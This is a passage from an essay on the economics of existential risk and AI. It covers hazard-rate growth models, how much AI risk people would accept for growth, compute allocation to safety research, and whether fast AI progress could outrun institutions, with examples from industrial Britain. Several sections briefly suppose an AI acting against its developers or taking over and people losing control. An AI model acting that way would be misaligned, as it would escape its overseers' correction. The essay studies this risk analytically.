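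About 25 years later, consumption is 65 percent higher, so another 1 percent of it matters less. The hazard rate has reached nearly 0.18 percent, and the future is more valuable. The gain from extra safety now equals the loss of consumption, and from this point the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. In the long run, technology still grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption grows by only 0.8 percent, and the hazard rate falls by about 0.4 percent a year. The hazard rate therefore follows an inverted U, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". They chose parameters that put the peak near year 100 to make the curve easy to see, so that date is not a forecast.

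They also find it unappealing that the planner does nothing for a century and then acts abruptly. If the first small sacrifices greatly reduced danger, the planner would start early, and effort and danger could rise together for a while. The long-run decline would stay the same.

### Why survival depends on γ

Civilisation can be doomed even when the hazard rate is low. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. But if the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 87 percent. Indefinite survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its total over all future years is finite.

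In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model this happens only if γ is greater than 1. Once the planner is making sacrifices, the balance above gives δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v). When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while extra consumption becomes less and less valuable, and the planner pushes the hazard rate towards zero. When γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling. Extra consumption and the future gain value at the same rate, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe eventually comes. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

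Whether wealth can buy lasting safety therefore depends on γ, a number that describes people's preferences. Macroeconomists mostly estimate γ to be above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central value. But the estimates come from ordinary choices about saving and work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner warn that people's wish to keep their consumption steady may not indicate how cautious they would be about extinction.

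Even in this favourable model, civilisation has only about a 65 percent chance of surviving, counting from the simulated present. Only about 3 percentage points of the 35 percent risk come in the 25 years before the peak. Nearly all the rest builds up over the following centuries, when society is rich, cautious and making huge sacrifices for safety, but the hazard rate is falling slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate that a sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise civilisation's probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. It would skip ten years at a hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year and otherwise follow the same path.

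### Faster growth under state risk and transition risk

The ten-year leap helps because the danger in this model is a *state risk*, a danger from having a technology. While nuclear arsenals exist, every year brings some chance of a war. If a stage of technology lasts 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe during that stage is about 10 percent. If society gets through it in 25 years, the chance is about 5 percent. If society stopped at that stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Slow growth may not prevent it either. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at a constant percentage rate eventually meets that condition, but growth by a fixed amount each year does not.

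With a pure state risk, faster growth does not raise the peak of the hazard curve, because the hazard rate depends on the level of technology and not on how fast society got there. A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* had suspected that faster growth would raise the peak, leaving the total danger about the same.

The reader's intuition fits a *transition risk*, the danger of introducing a technology. If five new technologies each have a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation when people first use them, the total risk is just under 5 percent, whether they arrive over five years or fifty. Stopping after the second would avoid the risk from the other three. Gan (2026) applies the same distinction to AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. People can misuse a model, or the model can act against its developers' intentions, in any month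 that it is running. Training a stronger model carries a separate danger, however slowly the developers go.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner include transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, acceleration makes no difference, as in the example of the five technologies. If ζ is above 1, introducing two technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after the other, and acceleration raises the total risk unless policy responds.

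If the planner does respond, acceleration is safe over a much wider range. Once sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. Doubling the pace could then raise the hazard rate almost 32-fold, before any policy response, and still leave civilisation safer overall. This result comes mostly from the assumption that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which covers any number of laboratories, but note that the assumption fails for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

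In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and reduces danger. But in a passage reprinted by the business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

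Acceleration helps only if it speeds up safety along with everything else. If dangerous technology advances faster while protections keep improving at their old pace, a society that would probably have survived can become certain to suffer a catastrophe.

### How much AI risk to accept for growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how long a society should use an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the 1 percent risk from another year of use then offsets being 10 percent richer from then on. Jones assumed that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption.

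If γ is 1, consumption has to rise about 55-fold before people become unwilling to gamble. That takes 40 years, and by then there is a one-in-three chance that everyone is dead. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, so people become unwilling to gamble when they are only 57 percent richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of about 4 percent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner model a single gamble at the start, in which an AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year forever. They calculate the largest chance of extinction that a planner would accept. The table compares their answers for a discount rate of 3 percent a year with those from Jones's rule.

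| Curvature γ | Total risk accepted under Jones's rule | One-off risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |

At γ = 0.7, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1 and conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

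The two columns differ enormously at γ = 2, and much of the gap comes from how far each paper assumes people are above the consumption level at which life is just worth living. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at about a dollar a year for someone with an ordinary income in a rich country. People that far above the minimum are already close to the ceiling on utility, so AI can add almost nothing to theirs. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated present, people consume about nine times the minimum. With that ratio, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a tolerable risk of about 21 percent at γ = 1.5 and 6 percent at γ = 2. No particular percentage from these models is reliable, but the pattern of greater caution at higher γ holds throughout.

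The discount rate matters as well. With γ at 1.5, the same planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as extinction came at least 196 years later. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so a year of life that far away gets less than a third of one percent of the weight of a year now. Many philosophers would reject this way of valuing future people.

Jones also considers an AI that speeds up medical progress. If it lets people live much longer, the planner accepts a considerably higher risk of extinction, even with a high γ, because the planner is then risking lives to extend lives. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

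### How much to spend, and when

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American output per person. Spread over twenty years, this would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. His fuller model usually supports spending at least 1 percent a year, even if people care nothing for future generations.

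Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. That is the closest this literature comes to evidence about a novel hazard. It shows that a rich country will give up a lot of output for safety when a new danger is already killing people, but not that it would have done so before the first death. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly 0.0001 percent of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite this estimate, think the true sacrifice is much larger because the figure excludes the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters.

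Jones's calculation of what people should be willing to pay also assumes that the money would remove the danger. If researchers do not know how to make a technology safe, spending 5 percent of GDP may do little to reduce the danger. He ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should pay for safety research.

Believing that extinction is likely may even weaken the incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction seems to rise, and so gain less by investing in the future. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year, there is only a 36 percent chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit due in fifty years. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why humanity spends too little on climate change, pandemics and AI safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations contain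 the same effect, because the value of the future includes only the years that civilisation survives.

The growth models also imply that a society should buy most of its safety late, when it is rich. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion for AI. In Gan's scenario, a company moves from automated programming to systems better than any human expert in 18 months. It divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. With 5 percent for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan took from other people's judgements. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent throughout, by serving customers less, cuts the risk to 58 percent. If customers lose the same amount of service but the company uses over a third of its computing power for safety at the start and less later, the risk falls to 51 percent.

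The models' results differ because safety works differently in them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a sacrifice for safety lowers the hazard rate only in the year it is made, so there is no advantage in starting before the danger is large. In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that protects against every later danger. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for novel hazards. COVID-19 vaccines, for example, came quickly partly because of earlier research on related viruses. A society that waits until it feels rich enough to care about safety may therefore lack the research it needs.

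### When the planner does not know the danger

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knows the hazard rate of every technology before it arrives, an assumption that leaves out most of what makes a hazard novel. In 1981 no government could have estimated how many people AIDS would kill, and nobody has measured the 0.1 percent annual hazard rate used in the simulation.

With the simulation's parameters, a planner who believed the hazard rate was a tenth of its true size would begin the sacrifices about 70 years late. By then the annual risk would be about four times as high as when they should have begun. Overestimating the danger would lead people to give up consumption unnecessarily, which is the mistake Wildavsky worried about.

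The planner also acts as soon as action is worthwhile. Real governments have taken much longer. The adaptation lag for American steamboat boilers, for example, was about 40 years. If the planner responded 40 years late, the hazard rate would more than double in the meantime.

Earthquakes give another reason for doubt. Spain has prepared for them far less than Japan because strong earthquakes are rare there, though Spaniards presumably value their lives just as much. People cannot learn from experience to prepare for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

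Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their conclusion. They claim only that faster growth makes society care more about safety sooner, and that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh this. They also warn readers not to treat their result as an argument against regulation, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

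### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the idea that humanity is passing through a brief dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* argues that preventing existential risk is less valuable if the risk is high. If every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to only four and a half, because the later centuries remain just as dangerous. Reducing today's risk is enormously valuable only if the danger will soon fall, and the inverted U is one of the main reasons to expect that it will.

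Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier model, from 2020, in which danger rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. A rich society in that model reduces danger by consuming less and making more safety goods. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, he considered the model the best argument for a temporary time of peril but objected that the most worrying risks come from technology, not consumption. Buying fewer cars and holidays, for example, does not reduce the danger from a virus that laboratories already know how to make.

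Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the model in their 2024 draft is robust to this criticism. The inverted U still appears in that model, even though better technology raises the hazard rate whenever people keep consuming the same share of what it makes possible.

The reply answers only part of the objection. Danger in the new model comes from technology, but sacrificing consumption still reduces it by enough to outweigh the effect of technology, because β is larger than α. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts could still ask why β should be larger. Giving up consumption can reduce danger a great deal if it means forgoing a risky industrial process, but it may do little once the instructions for an engineered pathogen are public, or when researchers don't know what would work, as with an HIV vaccine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose β for their simulation without measuring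 it, and there are no data for measuring it for a hazard that nobody has met.

### Free riders and races

A single planner cares about everyone who would die in a catastrophe, while a national government mainly counts its own citizens. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of five countries. A planner would buy it immediately, since the total benefit is $30 billion, but no country would buy it alone, at a loss of $4 billion. Growth can help by making safety worth more. If each country came to value the measure at $12 billion, any of them would gain by paying for it alone, though each would still prefer another to pay. Free riding could then delay the fall in risk without preventing it, provided civilisation survived the delay.

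Growing richer makes it harder to escape a race between rivals than to reduce other hazards only in the sense that wealth helps less here. Slowing a dangerous technology means giving up position as well as some consumption, and we can infer little from marginal utility about how much a government will give up to avoid falling behind an enemy. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's early model, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that fear of rivals can drive dangerous technology however high consumption is. Americans were more than twice as rich in the mid-1980s as in 1949, yet by the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Stockpiles fell as the rivalry eased, and reaching a particular level of income does not seem to have caused the decline.

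Growiec and Prettner see the same problem with AI. Even if American companies agreed to slow down, competition with China might remain. Decision-makers may also be far less cautious than the average person. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at something like 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build more capable systems. Each may believe that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the lead. If so, greater wealth would not change the decision.

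Agreements could make companies act more like a single planner, but so far they have been modest. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies promised the White House that they would monitor their models' abilities and alignment and let independent auditors check the results. Gan points out that the accord set aside no computing power for safety research.

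## Whether AI-driven growth could outrun institutions

In the growth models where wealth eventually brings safety, a planner responds to a new danger as soon as a response is worth its cost. Many people who worry about AI doubt that real governments could respond anywhere near that fast. AI systems do a growing share of research, so discoveries come sooner, including dangerous ones. But legislatures, courts and regulators work at the speed at which people can meet, argue and learn. The adaptation lag therefore stays about the same while new hazards arrive more often, so more of them are uncontrolled at any one time.

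This argument could fail in three ways. Hazards might depend on how fast people adopt a technology, and adoption is usually much slower than invention. AI might speed up the work of governments as much as that of laboratories. And more uncontrolled hazards at once do not necessarily mean more total danger.

### Safety on a fixed clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly argue that faster growth is safer, but they also give an example in which it is fatal:

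δ = A × x

A = (1 + t)^k

x = (1 + t)^−2

As in their main model, δ is the hazard rate and A is the level of technology. Here k sets how fast technology advances over time, t, and x is the danger that remains after society has taken its safety measures. This remaining danger falls steadily as those measures improve, but it doesn't fall faster when technology speeds up.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−cumulative risk). When k is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). When k is 1 or more, it is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. The table measures time in centuries, so the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year.

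| k | Hazard rate after a century | Chance of surviving the first century | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% a year | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.35% a year | 56% | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.47% a year | 51% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.50% a year | 50% | Infinite | 0 |

People living in these four societies would have trouble telling them apart, because the danger falls every year in all of them and their chances of surviving the first century are similar. But when k is 1, the danger falls so slowly that the society has only a 1 percent chance of lasting 99 centuries.

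If improvements in safety speed up along with technology, the result reverses. Suppose k is 0.5 and everything happens twice as fast. Society passes through the same dangers in half the time, so cumulative risk drops from 2 to 1 and the chance of survival rises from 14 to 37 percent. If only the dangerous technology speeds up, so that k goes from 0.5 to 1, the chance of survival drops to zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect policy to respond to technology, so that x falls faster when A rises faster. In their main model, the prospect of faster growth makes society safer even before the growth arrives, because people will sacrifice more now to protect a better future. But this requires people to foresee both the growth and the danger. Real governments don't adjust at once, as an ideal planner would, but they don't ignore technology altogether either. The more slowly they react, the closer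 they come to the example in which faster growth is fatal.

It also matters which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccine research while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### More hazards at once

If society takes a fixed time to control each new hazard, faster arrival leaves more of them uncontrolled at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a new technological hazard appears every five years and society takes 20 years to control each one. Four hazards are then uncontrolled at any time. If hazards arrive ten times as often, every six months, and control still takes 20 years, the number rises to 40. It stays at four only if the time needed for control also falls tenfold, to two years.

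The total danger from new hazards depends on how many are uncontrolled at once and on how long the period of faster research lasts. If a century of research at the old pace produces 20 hazards, and each is uncontrolled for 20 years, the total is 400 hazard-years. The total is also 400 if AI compresses that research into a decade and each hazard still takes 20 years to control. If each uncontrolled hazard has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 33 percent at either pace, but the faster pace concentrates it in 30 years instead of about 115. If the faster pace also made society rich enough to control each hazard in 10 years, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18 percent.

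But the total rises if too few people work on the hazards. Suppose a society has enough specialists to work on five hazards at once, which is more than it needs at the old pace. If 20 hazards arrive within a decade, most of them have to wait, and the last ones wait more than 50 years before anyone starts on them. The total rises to 925 hazard-years, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 60 percent.

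Hazards can also make one another worse. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals does more harm during a pandemic. Even with enough specialists, compressing the century raises the total time that pairs of hazards spend uncontrolled together, summed over all pairs, from 550 years to more than 3,100.

The society also learns less from each hazard. At the old pace, it brings the first hazard under control just as the fifth appears, so it can apply the lessons to the last 16. At the faster pace, all 20 appear before it has controlled any of them. Wildavsky's trial and error requires people to learn from one failure before the next occurs, and a tenfold speed-up could leave no time for that.

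### A century in a decade

The tenfold figure comes from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts that AI will bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This hardly affects the overall pace while AI does only a little of the world's thinking, but once AI does about as much as people do, the growth rate of the combined total jumps to near AI's rate.

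To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a much riskier course.

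If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up and people do not. They compare it to a world where technology changes at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. Even in the emergency of late 2020, when everyone involved was trying to hurry, the American drug regulator did not hold a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

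MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a decade would bring hard decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons or people who might use AI to seize power, and that governments should prepare some answers beforehand. They do not claim that such a decade would be worse than slow progress.

AI researchers have been less sure that progress would speed up so much. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of the point when machines can outperform people at every task, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years. The answers had hardly changed since 2016. The survey is old for this field and measures opinion, but it shows that many experts expected a delay between capable AI and much faster technological progress.

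### Industrial Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and in the early nineteenth century its factory towns grew faster than anyone could govern them. Manchester's population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, but the town did not become a borough until 1838, according to Campop, a group of population historians at Cambridge.

The historian Simon Szreter, in *Health and Wealth*, argues that rapid growth disrupts a society and often harms health before improving it. Death rates were especially high in the towns that produced the new industrial wealth. They rose in the 1830s and 1840s, when cholera struck for the first time and smallpox returned after vaccination had almost eliminated it.

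Cost was a bigger obstacle than ignorance. The General Register Office published death figures for each town, and government officials called many of the deaths preventable. But a reform of 1835 had handed town government to shopkeepers and other small property owners, who refused to spend money on sewers and clean water because their taxes would have paid for them. Parliament tried to make towns act with the Public Health Act of 1848, and most resisted. Heavy investment began only in the 1870s, after Parliament had given many working men the vote in town elections. These men stood to benefit from sanitation without paying most of the cost. In Birmingham the industrialist Joseph Chamberlain won their support for a large programme of public spending.

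Szreter's history implies an adaptation lag of about 40 years, much the same as for steamboat boilers. The slow part was a change in who held power. Szreter points out in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* that the men who finally made the change had been children in the 1830s.

Szreter also shows that growth can weaken protections a country already has. Parish churches had registered births and deaths since 1538, but they lost track of who lived in the growing towns. In 1834 the government overhauled the Poor Law, the old system of relief for the poor, and spending on it fell from about 2 percent of national income to 1 percent. Some of Britain's institutions therefore weakened as the country grew, whereas people who argue that growth could outrun institutions usually assume that institutions stay the same.

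Historians dispute whether growth made the towns deadlier. Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in large towns was only 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, objects that the figure for the 1830s rests on burial records from Glasgow alone, and the figure for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport found that deaths rose in the 1830s, mainly among children aged one to four, but that they also rose in the countryside and stayed high until about 1870. A deadlier form of scarlet fever fits this pattern better than bad town government does. After Szreter and Mooney challenged these findings, Davenport repeated the analysis with their method in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy.

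Earlier history also counts against a simple link between rapid growth and ill health. British towns grew very fast between about 1780 and 1820 while their death rates fell. By 1850 even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier.

Davenport's evidence makes it doubtful that growth raised death rates, but it doesn't contradict most of Szreter's account of the delay. English life expectancy stagnated from about 1820 to 1870, while the urban population grew from 4.2 million to 14 million, according to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*. British output per person grew by well over half in the same period. Some of the stagnation came from people moving from the countryside to less healthy towns, which increased their exposure to disease even if the towns got no worse. Still, the country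 became much richer over half a century while life expectancy failed to rise, and it put off building the sewers and water supplies that would have helped. The economist Richard Easterlin (1999) concluded from the wider history of infectious disease that public action had been essential to controlling it, and that economic growth was helpful but not necessary.

Japan after the Second World War is a strong counterexample to Szreter's claim that rapid growth harms health. Income per head grew by about 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, many times as fast as in industrial Britain, and life expectancy rose by more than ten years. But Japan could copy vaccines, antibiotics and sewers that other countries had developed. It did much worse with a hazard nobody had dealt with before. In 1956 doctors at Minamata reported a strange nervous disease that turned out to be mercury poisoning from fish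 that a chemical factory had contaminated. The factory kept discharging mercury until 1968.

Fast growth is therefore much less dangerous for a country that is catching up with others than for one that is the first to encounter a problem. The countries leading AI development would, like Britain, encounter the problems first.

### Slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects.

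AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI makes discovery twelve times as fast, the total drops from twelve years to eight years and four months, so drugs reach patients only about 1.4 times as fast. If most of AI's effects reach society in this way, its hazards will also arrive gradually, and institutions will have time to respond.

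This reasoning works best for harm that comes from widespread use, such as a flawed system that banks adopt to decide who gets a loan. It works less well for harm that a few people can cause. A criminal can use a program that finds weaknesses in software without a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, but protective technologies have to go through the slow steps. The trials that delay a new cancer drug would also delay a treatment for an engineered virus. Slow adoption may therefore hold back defences more than attacks, at least for the most dangerous technologies.

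Kapoor and colleagues want slow institutions reformed, for example by using more computer simulation to speed up drug testing, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they do not want to rely on developers to make every model safe. This position is close to Wildavsky's.

### Faster defence

Some writers expect AI to shorten the adaptation lag as much as it speeds up the arrival of hazards. James Pethokoukis argues this in *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter Faster, please! He repeats Wildavsky's argument for resilience but adds the condition "assuming adequate governance", which people who worry about growth outrunning institutions doubt will be met.

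Growth models show that slowing down also has dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The world might be safer than today's at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of these repeats would eventually end in catastrophe.

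AI could plausibly speed up some kinds of protection a great deal. It can look for software flaws for programmers to repair, and it can help design vaccines. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, and to remove rules that needlessly hinder officials from using AI. But they don't think people can leave everything to future AI systems. Some dangers will arrive before anyone has a highly capable AI that they can trust. Some remedies also work only if people agree on them early. One example is a deal to share power after advanced AI arrives, which the eventual winners would have little reason to accept by then.

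Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy that can do without people. Britain's experience in the 1840s supports them. Officials already had good statistics on where people were dying, and better analysis would not have changed the votes of people who did not want to pay for sewers. AI can more easily shorten the time a government needs to understand a hazard than the time it needs to agree on a response.

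Some forms of safety may depend more on resources than on agreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) returns to the 18-month scenario in which a company develops AI better than any human expert, and people could permanently lose control of it. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of this will stay below roughly 1 percent and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

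In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the company did no safety research. Bringing it below the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so the work takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. Keeping both promises therefore requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

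A delay is especially useful in this scenario because the company's computing power quadruples every year. At full speed, the company uses half its computing power to build stronger models. If it does only safety research for the first year, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, Gan calculates an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. However, customers get no service for at least the first two years.

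Both numbers rest on judgement, so comparing them is more useful than relying on either one. The comparison suggests that a modest delay can do a lot of good if safety research continues during it and draws on the same growing resources as the technology. In the equation with safety on a fixed clock, the company would be slowing A while making x fall faster. A company racing its competitors would have little reason to choose such a plan on its own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resource limits and institutions, as well as on the technology.

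### AI progress and economic growth

There is strong evidence that AI itself is improving quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year, and improvements made after training added roughly another threefold gain. Together these were equivalent to increasing computation more than 30-fold every year. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, but two years later the best models outscored people with or studying for doctorates in science.

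It is harder to tell how much research AI can do without human direction, which matters most for the idea of a century in a decade. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI had made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results, but that there was a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models. Researchers can still move much faster if AI takes over only the parts that are easy to check.

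Economic growth has not accelerated comparably. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. World output grew by a little over 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, an ordinary rate.

Economists give several reasons why rapid progress in AI might not raise growth quickly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which AI automates some tasks while others remain bottlenecks. If AI did half the work in an economy instantly and the other half took as long as before, output would only double, however good the AI became. New technologies can also follow a "J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising and training staff before productivity visibly rises. Statistics mostly don't count this work as investment. According to the review, even automating AI research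 produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) sets out three possibilities for long-run growth. Growth continues steadily if new ideas keep pace with new bottlenecks, explodes if ideas come faster, and stagnates if they come more slowly. Nobody can tell from present data which will happen, because under the J-curve, growth will look normal for a while even if AI eventually transforms the economy.

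AI could create new hazards before it speeds up economic growth, however. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it is available, whether or not firms have learned to use it profitably. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, people would be about 2.6 times as rich after ten years and, according to the growth models, willing to give up much more for safety. But if incomes keep growing by 2 percent a year while AI improves at its recent pace, people will face whatever hazards it brings in ten years with only about a fifth more income than they have now.

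## What the first years of advanced AI show

ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, came out in November 2022, so advanced AI has been in wide use for about four years. In that time companies and governments have faced several new hazards and near misses. Most were in computer security, where AI can find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. There are few enough cases to examine each one for who was exposed, how fast the response came and whether wealth helped.

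### Who is exposed

People in rich countries use AI more than people in poor ones. Microsoft estimated from data on its own products that about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about one in seven in the rest of the world. Jobs in rich countries are also more exposed to AI, because more of them are done at a desk. In *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, Melina (2024) estimated for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI could put 33 percent of jobs at risk in advanced economies, 24 percent in emerging ones and 18 percent in low-income ones.

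Melina also expected AI to improve about 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies. Earlier in 2024, IMF economists had estimated that AI would affect, for better or worse, about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. If both sets of figures are right, AI would endanger about 55 percent of the affected jobs in advanced economies and 69 percent in low-income ones. Rich countries would then be more exposed but somewhat less vulnerable, at least to this kind of harm. The estimates are based on what each occupation involves, not on observed job losses, and AI has become much more capable since 2024.

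How much people use AI has little effect on their exposure to the most dangerous hazards. An engineered virus could reach a village where nobody has used a chatbot, and a hacker can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use it.

### The AI Preparedness Index

The IMF also publishes an AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63, India 0.49 and Bangladesh 0.38, which is broadly the order of their incomes.

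COVID-19 is a reason not to expect much from preparedness scores, since the 2019 Global Health Security Index added little information about death rates beyond what income already provided.

The AI index is probably an even worse guide to harm, because the IMF designed it mainly to measure how well a country can adopt AI. Fast networks and skilled workers help a country profit from AI, but they also put more of its banks and power stations online, where hackers can reach them. Nobody can check the scores against results either, because there is no measure of the harm AI has done in each country. Epidemiologists, by contrast, could compare preparedness with excess deaths soon after the pandemic began.

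### A head start for defenders

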